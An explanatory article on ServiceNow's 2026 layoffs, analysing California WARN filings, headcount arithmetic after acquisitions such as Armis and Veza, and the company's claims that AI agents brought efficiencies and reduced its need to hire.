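# ServiceNow's 2026 layoffs and its restructuring towards AI

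## What ServiceNow is and how it cut jobs in June and July 2026

ServiceNow is an American company that sells business software by subscription. In June and July 2026 it laid off hundreds of employees in two rounds about seven weeks apart. The second round began six days after the company reported quarterly sales above Wall Street's expectations. ServiceNow said it was running more efficiently, hiring people with AI skills and keeping its total staff at January's level. That statement is consistent with several explanations for the layoffs. AI may have made the company more efficient, ServiceNow may have needed to fit thousands of employees from acquired companies under a fixed total, or investors may have wanted higher profits.

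### The company and its software

The engineer Fred Luddy started ServiceNow in San Diego in 2004, and the company now has its headquarters in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. Its best-known product is software for IT service management, the daily work of a company's computer department. When an employee's laptop fails, they fill in a form. The software then opens a record of the request, sends it to the right technician, collects a manager's approval if needed, and tracks the case until someone closes it. ServiceNow sells similar software for human resources and customer service. In job adverts listed on Zippia's *ServiceNow jobs in San Diego, CA*, ServiceNow says it has more than 8,100 customers, including 85 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

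The newer part of the business is AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as resolving an IT request, with little human help. While the older software passes the laptop request to a technician, an agent tries to diagnose and fix the fault without one. ServiceNow also sells tools for supervising agents. Gillin (2026), in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*, reported new products of both kinds in October.

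ServiceNow's chief executive is Bill McDermott, a former head of the German software company SAP. ServiceNow had a reputation for growing without layoffs, and Fortune (2023) interviewed its finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, in June 2023 partly about how it had avoided them. At that time, the company had just over $7 billion in annual revenue and more than 20,000 employees. By the end of 2025, it had 29,187 employees.

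That last figure is the company's headcount, the number of people it employs. Layoffs reduce headcount, as does attrition, meaning other departures, when the company doesn't replace the people who leave. Headcount grows when the company hires people or buys another company and keeps its staff. A company can therefore lay off hundreds of people and still employ more than it did in January, as ServiceNow did in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026), in *ServiceNow Lays Off More Staff in 'Global' Restructuring*, put its headcount at around 29,000 at the start of the year and around 30,000 at the end of July.

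### The two rounds

On 10 June ServiceNow notified the state of California that it would lay off employees in San Diego and Santa Clara. Two days later, the San Diego Union-Tribune reported the San Diego cuts under the headline "ServiceNow's CEO said no layoffs. Then fired 63 employees in San Diego". The layoffs extended beyond California. Salesforce Ben (2026), a trade site for people who work with software from ServiceNow's competitor Salesforce, reported that ServiceNow was laying off hundreds of staff.

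According to People Matters (2026), a human-resources news site, McDermott promised at the beginning of the year that ServiceNow would end 2026 with the headcount it started with. The company can keep that promise and still lay people off, as long as it hires as many people as it dismisses. But local readers, and evidently some staff, took it as a promise of no layoffs.

On 22 July, ServiceNow reported second-quarter subscription revenue of $3.88 billion and raised its forecast for the year. On 28 July it filed two more notices in California, for the same two offices as in June. The next day it confirmed to reporters that it was laying off more people, and Martin quotes it as calling the changes "global in nature". The Union-Tribune ran a story that day about San Diego workers who thought they had survived the layoffs. On 30 July, *ServiceNow restructures, hundreds of jobs cut* (Narayan,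 2026) reported that the company had not disclosed the exact number of job cuts.

In California, the layoffs from the June notices took effect on 17 August, and those from the July notices on 28 September. People who received notice in June were therefore still employees in late July, so the headcount of about 30,000 from that time presumably includes them.

Accounts of how staff heard the news come from employees who had just lost their jobs, and ServiceNow has not published one. IBTimes UK's *'I Worked Late. Woke Up Fired'* (2026) describes emails at seven in the morning and muted meetings, and reports that to the employees the layoffs "came out of nowhere". Their surprise is plausible, because anyone still employed in late July had kept their job through one round of layoffs and then seen the company raise its forecast.

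Israel is the only country outside the United States that the press has named as a location of the cuts. CTech's *ServiceNow continues layoffs as it restructures around AI* (2026) reported that ServiceNow had dismissed some employees in Israel, where it had recently bought several companies, the largest of them the cybersecurity firm Armis. CTech did not report how many people were dismissed there or whether they came from the acquired firms or ServiceNow's older Israeli staff, which would help show how far the acquisitions led to the layoffs. It said the scope of the cuts in other regions was unclear, and ServiceNow has not published a breakdown by country.

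### What a WARN notice is

The most reliable numbers come from California's layoff filings. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give written notice of mass layoffs at least 60 days ahead. California has a stricter version of the law with the same 60-day minimum. ServiceNow gave 68 days' notice in June and 62 days' notice in July.

The two laws have different thresholds, according to *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, from California's Employment Development Department (EDD). The federal law covers employers with at least 100 full-time employees. It applies to a layoff of 500 or more people within 30 days, or of 50 to 499 people if they make up at least 33 per cent of the full-time workforce at a single site. California's law has no percentage test. It applies to a layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days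 at any establishment that has employed at least 75 people in the past year.

ServiceNow's largest filing covered 154 people at its headquarters. A layoff of that size would meet the federal test only if the headquarters had fewer than about 470 full-time employees, which is hard to believe of a company with 29,000. So these layoffs very likely left a public record because they happened in California. A cut of the same size at a large office in a state that relies on the federal rule would require no notice.

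A notice goes to the affected employees, the EDD, the local workforce development board and the chief elected official of the local government. It must give:

- the address of the site and a contact at the company;
- whether the layoff is permanent or temporary, and whether the whole site will close;
- the date of the first departures and the schedule for later ones;
- the job titles affected, with the number of people in each.

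Under a state amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026, employers must also state whether they will arrange help for the people they lay off, such as an orientation session through the local board, and must describe the state's food assistance programme (California EDD, *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, 2026).

The employer does not have to give a reason for the layoff, and it owes an explanation only when it gives less than 60 days' notice. The filings are good evidence of how many people lost their jobs, where, when and in what positions, but they don't show whether AI was the cause.

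### The four California filings

ServiceNow filed four WARN notices in 2026. The two from June are in the state's own list, California EDD's *WARN report for 7/1/25 to 6/30/26*, which ends on June 30. The July figures come from LayoffTracker, a website that republishes WARN notices. It has separate pages for San Diego and Santa Clara, both titled *ServiceNow Inc* (2026).

| Notice date | Office | Employees | Takes effect | Source |
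|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 4801 Eastgate Mall, San Diego | 63 | 17 August | California EDD |
| 10 June | 2225 Lawson Lane, Santa Clara | 54 | 17 August | California EDD |
| 28 July | 4801 Eastgate Mall, San Diego | 133 | 28 September | LayoffTracker |
| 28 July | 2225 Lawson Lane, Santa Clara | 154 | 28 September | LayoffTracker |
| **Total** | | **404** | | |

All four are permanent layoffs. The July round cut 287 people, about two and a half times the 117 cut in June. Over both rounds, the Santa Clara office lost 208 people and the San Diego office lost 196.

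133 of the July layoffs were almost certainly in San Diego, although WARN Firehose's *ServiceNow Layoffs & WARN Notices* (2026), a page on another tracking site, places them in San Jose, a city next to Santa Clara. That would put all 287 of the Californian layoffs in July in Silicon Valley. The page otherwise has the same four numbers and the same total as LayoffTracker. But LayoffTracker gives a street address for the 133, and it is the San Diego office from the June filing. LayoffTracker's June entries also match the state's list exactly, which is a reason to trust its July ones. The Chinese financial site 中财网 likewise reported 133 layoffs in San Diego and 154 in Santa Clara, in *ServiceNow加州裁近300人 AI转型加速优化结构* (2026), whose title begins "ServiceNow cuts nearly 300 in California".

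The tracker's city column also contains mistakes. Its page, WARN Firehose's *WARN Act Layoffs in San Diego County, California* (2026), lists the 133 layoffs under San Jose, which is in a different county. The same page puts a Chick-fil-A restaurant in Long Beach and a FedEx site in West Los Angeles. The state's list puts the restaurant in Chula Vista and the FedEx site in San Diego, both in San Diego County.

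### How many people worldwide

ServiceNow has not published the total number of jobs it cut. The closest figure comes from a spokesperson, who told Business Insider that the restructuring affected a "low single-digit" percentage of the global workforce, according to People Matters. Business Insider also reported that the changes took place over several months, so the percentage appears to cover both the June and July rounds.

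If "low single-digit" means one to three per cent, the company cut between about 290 and 880 jobs from a headcount of 29,187. The California filings rule out the bottom of that range because they alone cover 404 people, or 1.4 per cent of the workforce, before counting anyone in Israel or elsewhere. A total between 450 and 900 would fit the filings, the company's phrase and the "hundreds" in press reports, but no public information narrows it further.

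Several things could explain the gap between 404 and the true total. The filings cover only the United States. WARN Firehose lists no ServiceNow notices from any state except California, but given the federal one-third rule, that is weak evidence that no one lost a job in those states. California requires no notice for a layoff of fewer than 50 people at a site in 30 days. The filings also exclude employees who resigned and vacancies that ServiceNow decided not to fill.

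Much larger numbers have circulated. The Bad Place (2026), an automated social-media account that posts machine-written news summaries, mentioned speculation in June that the cuts could reach 2,500 people. That would be 8.6 per cent of the workforce, well above a low single-digit share, and no filing or company statement supports it. Before the July round, Martin reported, unconfirmed Reddit posts predicted that it would be "bigger than round one", but gave no number. The prediction proved correct in California.

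*AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) opens by reporting that the company had used AI agents to reduce headcount by 6,000. It is clear from the interview with McDermott behind the article that these were people ServiceNow would otherwise have hired during the year, so they do not belong in a count of layoffs.

### From August to December 2026

No third round of layoffs had been reported by early December 2026. In the interview that Kobie reported on 3 December, McDermott said headcount was flat and that the company had not laid off any staff because of AI. The latest official headcount was still 29,187, from the end of 2025, so outsiders could not yet check whether the total had fallen back from about 30,000.

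Some of that reduction may have come from resignations. On 19 October a Reddit user wrote that employees were resigning from ServiceNow, and blamed micromanagement by executives hired from outside. Another user, who claimed to have worked there for five to ten years, said they quit in 2026 because they were no longer proud of the company. The Daily Dot's *ServiceNow Employees Are Leaving Amid Layoffs and AI Push, Redditors Claim* (2026) collected these posts but could not verify any of them, including whether the writers had ever worked at ServiceNow. A few anonymous complaints cannot establish that attrition rose. If it did, ServiceNow could have moved closer to its year-end target without laying off more people or filing another notice.

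## The company's explanation: AI efficiencies and different skills

ServiceNow's executives argue that the company's own software now does much of the routine work that employees used to do, so it can grow without a bigger staff. They also say the jobs it still has to fill require different skills. If that is right, a growing company can have good reason to lay off some people while hiring others. ServiceNow has made this argument piecemeal, in press statements, speeches to investors and customers, and a few interviews.

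### The statements of June, July and December

*ServiceNow Lays Off Hundreds of Staff* (Martin, 2026) printed the company's response to the June round of layoffs. ServiceNow said its platform was "generating real AI efficiencies inside our own business" and that "we run the way we ask our customers to run". It also said it was hiring for AI skills and repeated McDermott's promise on headcount. ServiceNow did not say that AI had replaced anyone, but because it was answering a question about layoffs, most readers would take the efficiencies as the reason for them.

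In late July the company repeated most of its June explanation but no longer attributed the efficiencies to AI. Martin reported that it was now "driving efficiencies across the business", and it mentioned AI only in connection with the skills it was hiring for. Efficiencies described this broadly could include merging two finance teams after an acquisition or removing a layer of managers. ServiceNow also said it was making "necessary changes to how we are structured", which it had not said in June.

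By December, in his interview with the Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute, McDermott was denying that anyone had been laid off because of AI. Kobie only paraphrases the denial, so McDermott's wording may have been narrower.

All three statements can be true if "because of AI" means only that the company dismissed an employee after an AI agent took over that employee's tasks. ServiceNow says it automated the work of its help-desk staff and moved them to other jobs. It would then have laid off other people for other reasons, while AI was also making the company more efficient.

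The denial is harder to accept under a broader definition. An AI attribution is an employer's statement that AI caused or allowed a reduction in jobs, and AI can allow one indirectly. ServiceNow may have decided that AI would let it manage with January's headcount, then cut jobs to get back to that number. Or it may have dismissed people to make room for hires with AI skills. McDermott himself tied the headcount to AI in May, in a speech to investors transcribed in *ServiceNow Analyst Day 2026* (2026). He said the company would finish the year with "the exact headcount" it began with, and offered this as a sign that its platform was working inside the company. If AI is the reason the total could stay flat, it played some part in the layoffs that kept it flat.

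Earlier in the year, McDermott had described attrition as a way to keep total headcount level. The Mainstream's *ServiceNow CEO says AI gains will limit hiring as productivity rises* reports him as saying that the company did not have to "backfill" the jobs of people who left. ServiceNow later used layoffs as well, and none of the three statements explains why attrition was not enough.

### How the software handles a request

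ServiceNow runs its own offices on the software it sells. It promoted what it calls AI specialists at Knowledge, its annual customer conference, in Las Vegas in May 2026. These are AI agents that a manager assigns to a team much as they would a new employee. Kellie Romack, who runs the company's internal technology as chief digital information officer, said on ServiceNow's page about the conference that the specialists "execute workflows end to end".

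Pat Casey, the chief technology officer, gave investors the example of an employee whose email is broken. Such a case would go roughly like this:

1. The employee describes the problem in a chat window, in ordinary words.
2. A language model works out what they want. It looks up what the company's systems already hold about them, such as their equipment, their access rights and the rules that apply.
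3. The agent starts a workflow, a sequence of steps that the company has defined in advance, and the workflow makes the repair.
4. The agent closes the case and leaves a record of every step for a manager to check.
5. If the problem is too complex, the agent passes it to a human technician.

Because language models make mistakes, ServiceNow uses them to interpret requests and leaves the actions to workflows. John Ball, who runs ServiceNow's customer-management software, told investors that no company would put refunds or orders through a process that "might hallucinate". A model can still misread a request, but the workflow limits what the model can do next.

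In the scripted demonstration that followed Casey's talk, a manager at an invented company with a growing backlog added a specialist to the team in a few clicks, and it went on to handle 52 per cent of requests. Casey said that a customer with 100 people doing a job might manage with 50 or 80, and that the software would help customers "frankly save headcount". If ServiceNow runs the way it asks its customers to run, as it said in June that it does, then it too uses AI to employ fewer people in a given job.

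The company has also automated work outside the help desk. According to Walker (2026) in *ServiceNow Ran Agentic AI on Itself. Here's What Happened…*, sales staff used to wait four days on average for the finance team to answer certain queries and now get an answer in eight seconds. Romack attributed such gains to redesigning the process before automating it. In human resources, according to The Josh Bersin Company's *How ServiceNow Is Building the Agentic Future of HR*, an agent gives staff information by combining the company's workforce data with outside benchmarks and research, but a person still makes the decision.

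### The figures from May 2026

Romack told the conference that 90 per cent of ServiceNow's IT support requests no longer needed a person (BizTech Magazine, 2026). McDermott gave investors the same figure for customer cases and said the same was true of HR. In December 2025, Semafor had reported that agents were doing "90% of the soul-crushing work" in all three kinds of support team. The same round figure has therefore been used for three different things: IT requests, customer cases and a share of people's work.

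The difference matters for jobs because ServiceNow's figure for IT is a share of requests, and the share of technicians' time saved could be a good deal smaller. If a help desk receives 90 requests that take a technician five minutes each and ten that take 45 minutes each, software that resolves the 90 easy ones handles 90 per cent of the requests but only half of the work.

ServiceNow's claims about speed have also varied. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company's internal specialist resolved IT cases 99 per cent faster than human agents. On the October earnings call, McDermott put it at 85 per cent, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026). A case that takes a person 100 minutes would take the software one minute at the May figure and 15 at the October one. By October customers were using the specialist too, and their cases may be harder than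 ServiceNow's own, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean the software got worse.

The strongest evidence for the company's account is its claim that it redeployed most of the help-desk staff whose work it had automated to other jobs at the company. According to Walker, who quotes both Romack and the personnel chief Jacqui Canney, 85 per cent of these staff moved to security operations, AI operations and the centres where ServiceNow receives visiting executives. The other 15 per cent stayed to manage the agents, watching for errors and stepping in on unusual cases. Before moving anyone, Romack's department assessed each person's skills and discussed their career with them individually.

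The two shares add up to 100 per cent, so on this account nobody on the help desk lost their job to the software. That fits McDermott's denial in December. But Walker does not say how many people made up the 85 per cent, so the scale of the achievement is unclear. The article appeared on 25 May, 16 days before ServiceNow filed its first layoff notices, so it cannot show whether the redeployed staff kept their new jobs through the summer.

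Analysts at Forrester, a technology research firm, called ServiceNow's talk of moving the savings into higher-value work "the right line for a keynote", but thought it was the wrong advice for a technology chief planning next year's headcount. They expected companies to make decisions about staff before any careful redeployment plan was ready.

An HR business partner is a personnel specialist who advises the managers of a particular group of employees. According to Canney, each partner at ServiceNow now serves about 1,000 employees, up from about 400. Walker reports that the company made this change without layoffs or extra hires. ServiceNow had also said, in a commentary published by Fortune (2025) the previous December, that AI more than doubled productivity in its HR department.

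These ratios imply small numbers of people. Walker says that ServiceNow grew from 14,000 employees to nearly 30,000 over the period. If each employee has one partner, the company needed about 35 partners at the start and needs about 30 now, compared with 75 at the old ratio. ServiceNow therefore avoided creating about 45 jobs. AI agents may not account for the whole difference, since the company already had more than 20,000 employees by June 2023 and much of its growth came before then.

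### What a productivity gain counts

In May, McDermott told investors that ServiceNow's use of its own AI had been worth half a billion dollars to the company. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the breakdown in *ServiceNow just told Wall Street it's going to double again*, published in Fortune, which discloses that ServiceNow is one of its partners. MarketBeat's *ServiceNow Investor Day* reports the finance chief's figures from the same event, and Quartr's *ServiceNow (NOW) Investor Day 2025 summary* reports those from the year before.

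| When | Amount | What ServiceNow said it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor day 2025 | $350 million | "Enterprise value" from its internal AI agents | Quartr |
| Investor day 2025 | $100 million | Cost savings expected in 2025 | Quartr |
| May 2026 | $500 million a year | "AI-driven value" in 2025, including $100 million of operating savings | Lichtenberg |
| May 2026 | $300 million a year | Operating savings: $100 million in 2025 and $200 million more expected in 2026 | Lichtenberg, MarketBeat |
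| December 2026 | $1 billion | Savings the company hopes to make | Kobie |

Only a fifth of the $500 million came from ServiceNow's reduced spending. The rest most likely came from time that employees saved and people the company did not need to hire. Between the two investor days, the "value" figure rose by $150 million, while the cost savings for 2025 stayed at $100 million.

Time saved by AI lowers the payroll only if the company employs fewer people. ServiceNow has predicted that by 2030 AI agents could save an implementation consultant, who sets up software for customers, about 15 hours a week. A company can report the value of those hours as a gain, but if the consultant spends them on other projects, their salary stays the same. If consultants work 40 hours a week and each saves 15, five could do the work of eight, and the company could reduce its payroll by employing fewer of them.

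Avoided hiring (jobs a company says it would have filled but did not need to) keeps the payroll from growing. Its value depends on an estimate of how many people the company would otherwise have hired, which outsiders cannot check in the accounts. Redeployment often works the same way. A technician who moves from the help desk to the security team still draws a salary, but the security team has one fewer vacancy to fill.

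Removed spending, by contrast, lowers costs compared with the year before. It can come from cutting software licences, contractors or jobs. Neither Lichtenberg nor MarketBeat says how much of the $200 million expected in 2026 was staff pay. If ServiceNow counted laid-off employees' salaries as AI savings, it would be hard to maintain that no one lost their job because of AI. AI also has running costs. Romack told Walker that the company now has to manage its spending on tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for.

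ServiceNow's own sales pitch shows how much this distinction affects a customer's savings. Gina Mastantuono, the finance chief, described a customer whose team of 20 support analysts cost just over $1 million a year, about 90 per cent of it for labour. She said ServiceNow's agents could do 75 per cent of the team's work and cut the customer's total cost by 65 per cent. Only a tenth of the cost is for anything other than labour, so to save 65 per cent the customer would have to stop paying more than half of the analysts. A customer that redeployed all of them, as ServiceNow says it did with its own help desk, would save far less.

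The $1 billion figure is the least clear. Kobie reports it in the same sentence as the 6,000 jobs that McDermott said AI had made unnecessary, without defining it or giving the period it covers. It is more than three times the $300 million that Mastantuono expected in May if it means removed spending, and double the earlier $500 million if it means "value" in the looser sense. It may also be mostly the pay of people ServiceNow never hired, since $1 billion divided by 6,000 jobs is about $167,000 each, a plausible yearly cost for an employee of a software company. In that case, it would not reduce existing costs.

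### Hiring for different skills

The skills argument does not depend on these savings. A company that needs engineers who can build AI agents, and has more recruiters or event planners than it needs, can lay off some recruiters or planners and hire engineers while keeping its headcount the same. AI would then have changed which employees the company wants without doing the work of those it dismissed.

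ServiceNow did not say in its June or July statement which AI jobs it was filling, or how many. Its executives have spoken most about forward deployed engineers, who work directly with customers to get AI systems running. In May McDermott promised customers that any AI project would be live in under 100 days, and said the company had these engineers ready to help. On the October call he described how a team of them had built a consumer finance company a system that spots risks and sends them to the right staff. The company therefore had a use for people with these skills, but without hiring numbers it is unclear how much of the cut of 450 to 900 jobs this explains.

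ServiceNow also had a programme to retrain its existing staff. According to Semafor, every employee had taken an AI skills assessment by December 2025 and had begun learning the skills they would need. The company's training arm, ServiceNow University, aims to teach three million people by 2027, including employees, customers and partners, according to ServiceNow's *The human side of AI*. The layoffs therefore suggest either that the company judged some people too slow or too costly to retrain, which would support its argument about skills, or that it no longer had enough jobs for them, which would point to the headcount limit or to cost.

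Canney's remarks to Walker suggest another possible reason for job cuts. She said companies using AI agents have to choose whether to keep the traditional pyramid or become an hourglass, with few middle managers, or a diamond, with few entry-level jobs. She called these "conscious decisions" by management. A company that chose the hourglass would dismiss capable managers whose tasks no agent had taken over, and could describe this as a change in structure, which is close to what ServiceNow said in July. Canney did not say which shape ServiceNow had chosen.

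In September, after the second round of notices but before those layoffs took effect, ServiceNow published a forecast that AI would help to create jobs. *ServiceNow says the AI race will create a 'human renaissance' jobs boom* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the company expected Britain's technology, media and telecoms sector to add 432,000 jobs by 2031, a rise of 28.2 per cent. ServiceNow attributed the growth partly to demand for human skills such as problem solving and leadership, and also expected employers to need 16,000 more workers who know the programming language Python.

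The forecast is compatible with the layoffs, since a sector can grow while one company in it cuts jobs. But a prediction about Britain in 2031 does little to explain why ServiceNow dismissed people in California in 2026. The company was aiming for no headcount growth that year, whereas growth of 28.2 per cent would take it from 29,187 employees to about 37,400.

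## The headcount explanation: a fixed total and thousands of acquired staff

ServiceNow took over several companies in the first half of 2026 but kept its flat-headcount target, the aim of ending the year with as many employees as it had at the start. To meet that target, one person had to leave for every person who joined. On this explanation, that requirement led to the layoffs, and AI need not have taken over anyone's work. Business Insider gave a version of this explanation in July, reporting that ServiceNow was probably restructuring to streamline its operations while it absorbed two security companies, Armis and Veza, according to People Matters' *ServiceNow cuts several hundred roles as CEO targets flat headcount in 2026* (2026).

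### The wording of the target

McDermott told investors about the target on 22 April, on the first-quarter results call. When an analyst asked about the company's AI specialists, McDermott gave ServiceNow as an example of what they make possible. He said a company of its size could "exit the year into a new year with the same headcount". Hoodline's *ServiceNow Axes 63 San Diego Staffers After CEO's No‑Layoff Pledge* (2026), a local news report written with AI assistance, also quotes the remark. The Mainstream reported that he also said that month that the target would hold while ServiceNow integrated its acquisitions. Acquired staff therefore counted towards the total from the spring at the latest.

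In The Mainstream's paraphrase, headcount at the start of 2027 would be "similar" to early 2026, but in May McDermott told investors it would be "the exact headcount". The difference matters because one per cent of January's total of 29,187 is 292 people, slightly more than the 287 in the July notices in California. If ServiceNow had accepted a total within one per cent of January's, it could have met its target without those layoffs.

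### What ServiceNow bought

In 2025 ServiceNow agreed to buy Moveworks, which makes AI agents for IT and personnel questions, for $2.85 billion. Fortune reported that ServiceNow also acquired Logik.ai, whose software helps salespeople quote prices for complicated products. The two largest purchases of 2026 were the security companies Armis, whose software finds and monitors every device connected to a customer's network, and Veza, whose software tracks which people and programs can access which data. *ServiceNow completes Armis acquisition* (Intelligence Community News, 2026) gives the completion dates for both.

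Quartr's *ServiceNow (NOW) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the price of Veza at $1.2 billion and Armis at $7.6 billion. IT Pro's *ServiceNow wraps up $7.75 billion Armis acquisition* gives a slightly higher price for Armis. CTech lists the three smaller deals of 2026.

| Company | When | Price | In January's 29,187? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moveworks | December 2025 | $2.85 billion | Yes |
| Pyramid Analytics | February 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | No |
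| Veza | March 2026 | $1.2 billion | No |
| Traceloop | March 2026 | $60–80 million | No |
| Armis | 20 April 2026 | $7.6–7.75 billion | No |
| ai.work | July 2026 | Tens of millions of dollars | No |

The starting total already included Moveworks staff, so ServiceNow did not have to make room for them. McDermott has given only a combined figure for acquired staff. On the April call, Mastantuono described Veza as a small purchase and Pyramid Analytics as a smaller one, so Armis presumably brought most of the acquired staff who joined in 2026.

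An ordinary merger creates duplicate jobs. Armis had its own payroll, legal and marketing staff, and a buyer that already had large departments doing the same work might dismiss many of them. A fixed headcount can spread the cuts much further, because ServiceNow could keep an Armis engineer and dismiss a consultant in an unrelated part of the business.

ServiceNow seems to have wanted to keep the people it acquired. Mastantuono told investors in April that ServiceNow had bought Armis for its talent and technology, and McDermott said the heads of the acquired companies were now running development groups. Quartr's summary of the July results lists "no headcount reductions post-acquisition" among the company's plans, though executives may have said something narrower than this condensed phrase. A week later, CTech reported dismissals in Israel, where Armis has its roots. But if ServiceNow largely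 protected the acquired staff, most of the departures had to come from its existing workforce.

### How many people had to leave

McDermott said in his December interview that about 3,500 people had joined ServiceNow through acquisitions and that it would otherwise have hired another 6,000 during the year. Kobie quotes him as saying "I should have gone up 9,500 headcount this year" if the company had been "doing business as usual".

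| | Employees |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 29,187 |
| With 3,500 acquired staff | 32,687 |
| With 6,000 further hires ("business as usual") | 38,687 |
| Target for the end of 2026 | 29,187 |

Business as usual would have made the company a third larger. To finish with a flat headcount, it needed 3,500 net departures (everyone who leaves for any reason, minus everyone it hires). This figure excludes the 6,000 potential hires because ServiceNow could avoid hiring them without anyone leaving.

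ServiceNow probably laid off between 450 and 900 people worldwide, or 13 to 26 per cent of the 3,500 departures it needed. The other 2,600 to 3,050 had to come from attrition in excess of new hiring, equal to about 9 to 10 per cent of January's workforce.

ServiceNow does not appear to have published an attrition rate for 2026. The table below shows how many people, to the nearest hundred, it could have hired at three possible rates and still ended the year with the same headcount.

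| Attrition over the year | People leaving | Hires possible without layoffs | Hires possible with 900 layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,900 | None, and still 600 over target | 300 |
| 12% | 3,500 | None | 900 |
| 15% | 4,400 | 900 | 1,800 |

With attrition at 12 per cent, departures alone would have made room for all the acquired staff, provided that ServiceNow hired nobody. But the company said it was hiring for AI skills. If attrition was 12 per cent or higher, the layoffs made room for new recruits, and the headcount explanation becomes the same as the company's argument about skills. The acquisitions alone made layoffs unavoidable only if attrition was lower.

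Martin reported a headcount of about 30,000 in late July, which allows a rough check. If all 3,500 acquired people had arrived by then, departures from ServiceNow since January had exceeded hires by about 2,700, or nearly 390 a month. The employees named in the California notices were still on the payroll, so most of the 2,700 must have left in other ways. At the same pace, the remaining reduction of 800 or so needed to offset the acquisitions would have happened by early October without any layoffs.

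The case for layoffs is stronger if fewer than 3,500 acquired staff arrived in 2026, and some may have arrived earlier. Kobie attributes the 3,500 to two acquisitions and names Moveworks as one of them, but its staff were already in the January total. If only 1,500 of the 3,500 were new in 2026, net departures by late July would be about 700, or 100 a month. Five more months at that pace would remove another 500 people and leave ServiceNow about 300 over its target. However, the July figure is rounded, and an error of 300 in either direction would change these results considerably.

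Press reports at the time treated the remaining gap as a forecast of further cuts. 中财网 wrote on 1 August that there was still room for about 700 layoffs that year, apparently by subtracting the July cuts in California from a gap of 1,000. That probably overstated the risk to staff. Measured from a headcount of 29,187, the gap was about 800, and that headcount still included all 404 California employees who had received notices in June and July. Their departures would close half the gap, and layoffs already under way elsewhere and ordinary resignations could close the rest. This is consistent with the fact that no third round had been reported by early December.

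The acquisitions can help explain how many people had to leave, but only because management chose to limit total headcount and to count acquired staff towards that limit. ServiceNow could have kept its promise about hiring and still let the total rise by the number of people it acquired.

### The 6,000 jobs ServiceNow did not fill

Kobie doubted the figure of 6,000, which McDermott did not explain. ServiceNow had added fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025 and had never grown by 6,000 in a single year. Fortune (2024) put its headcount at 26,000 in October 2024, so it grew by only about 3,200 over the next 14 months, including the staff of companies it bought.

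One possible basis is revenue growth. In April ServiceNow forecast that subscription revenue would rise by 20.5 to 21 per cent in 2026, excluding currency effects, and 6,000 is 20.6 per cent of 29,187. McDermott may have assumed that without AI, staff numbers would grow as fast as sales. But according to Pasricha in *The People With Power at ServiceNow*, revenue had grown faster than headcount every year for at least a decade, a period that began well before AI agents.

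The figure also resembles an old hiring plan. In 2022 ServiceNow said it wanted to grow from just over 19,000 employees to 35,000 within a few years (Burton and Confino, 2022, *How ServiceNow is consolidating office space to reflect shrinking employee demand*). Adding 6,000 people to January's total gives 35,187. Either match could be a coincidence.

A forecast based on 2025 gives a lower number: headcount rose by at most 11.5 per cent that year, and the same rate in 2026 would have added about 3,300 people. McDermott could fairly reply that AI had already held down hiring in 2025. In July of that year, Axios' *AI saves tech firm $100 million in headcount costs* (2025) reported that ServiceNow was using AI to shrink its hiring plans. McDermott's December figures imply a cost of about $167,000 per employee. At that rate, the $100 million would pay for 600 people for a full year, or 1,200 people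 who joined halfway through.

Adding 1,200 people to the headcount growth of 2025 raises the rate to about 16 per cent, which would mean about 4,700 more people in 2026. That is well short of 6,000, even though the estimate is generous in counting people who came with Moveworks as if ServiceNow had recruited them.

AI would not deserve credit for every job left unfilled, either. Estrada (2023), in *ServiceNow’s CFO Gina Mastantuono on how the company won its first spot*, reported that the company had slowed its hiring in early 2022, when the economy worsened. It filled 1,500 vacancies that year with existing employees. Canney told Pasricha that hiring slowed considerably again in 2023, especially in personnel, finance and other administrative work. ServiceNow had therefore been limiting hiring through ordinary management for several years before it credited AI agents with doing so.

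The headline of Kobie's article treats the 6,000 as a reduction, although by McDermott's account headcount did not fall in 2026. The number depends entirely on the hiring forecast. If the forecast were 3,300 hires, the number would fall by 2,700 without any change in who works at the company. Avoided hiring can still hurt job seekers, and Axios called ServiceNow's smaller hiring plans a potential warning sign for them.

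### What staff had heard about growth and layoffs

Employees in San Diego objected that the June cuts conflicted with months of public assurances about a steady headcount, Hoodline reported. Their expectations also drew on statements McDermott made in April 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. He pledged that the pandemic would cause no layoffs at ServiceNow that year and promised to hire more than 1,000 people. He wanted employees focused on customers and "not worried about their own jobs" (Evans, 2020, *Transcending ‘No Layoffs’ Amid COVID-19, ServiceNow Hiring 1,000+*).

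When ServiceNow reduced its office space in October 2022, Canney told Burton and Confino that the company was "not going to be shrinking". Three months later, while other technology companies were laying off staff, McDermott said there would be "absolutely no layoffs in 2023". Mastantuono defended that pledge in her interview with Estrada and said people often asked her how the company managed it.

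By January 2026 the discussion included AI, but the company's reassurance was similar. *ServiceNow Claims AI Handles 90% of Its Customer Service Queries* (Mitchell, 2026) reported McDermott as saying that ServiceNow had made no layoffs and was retraining its customer service staff for other roles. His statement made no commitment for the rest of the year.

There is no sign that McDermott promised to avoid layoffs in 2026. The San Diego Union-Tribune's headline attributed the words "no layoffs" to him, but The Bad Place's machine-written summary of the article (*ServiceNow's CEO said no layoffs. Then fired 63 employees in San Diego*, 2026) mentions only a pledge to keep headcount steady. Hoodline's headline also mentioned a "no-layoff pledge", but its article quoted his April remark about headcount. Both headlines appear to turn a statement about total headcount into one about individual jobs.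 He may have said more to employees in private. Business Insider reported that he had told them about the target early in the year, but People Matters' account of that report includes no promise about layoffs.

A company that has stopped recruiting can keep its headcount flat and still lay people off, because acquired staff add to the total. If 100 people join through an acquisition and 60 others resign, the company must lay off 40 to return to its original headcount. McDermott's wording in 2026 was much weaker than the 2023 pledge, and he no longer ruled out layoffs.

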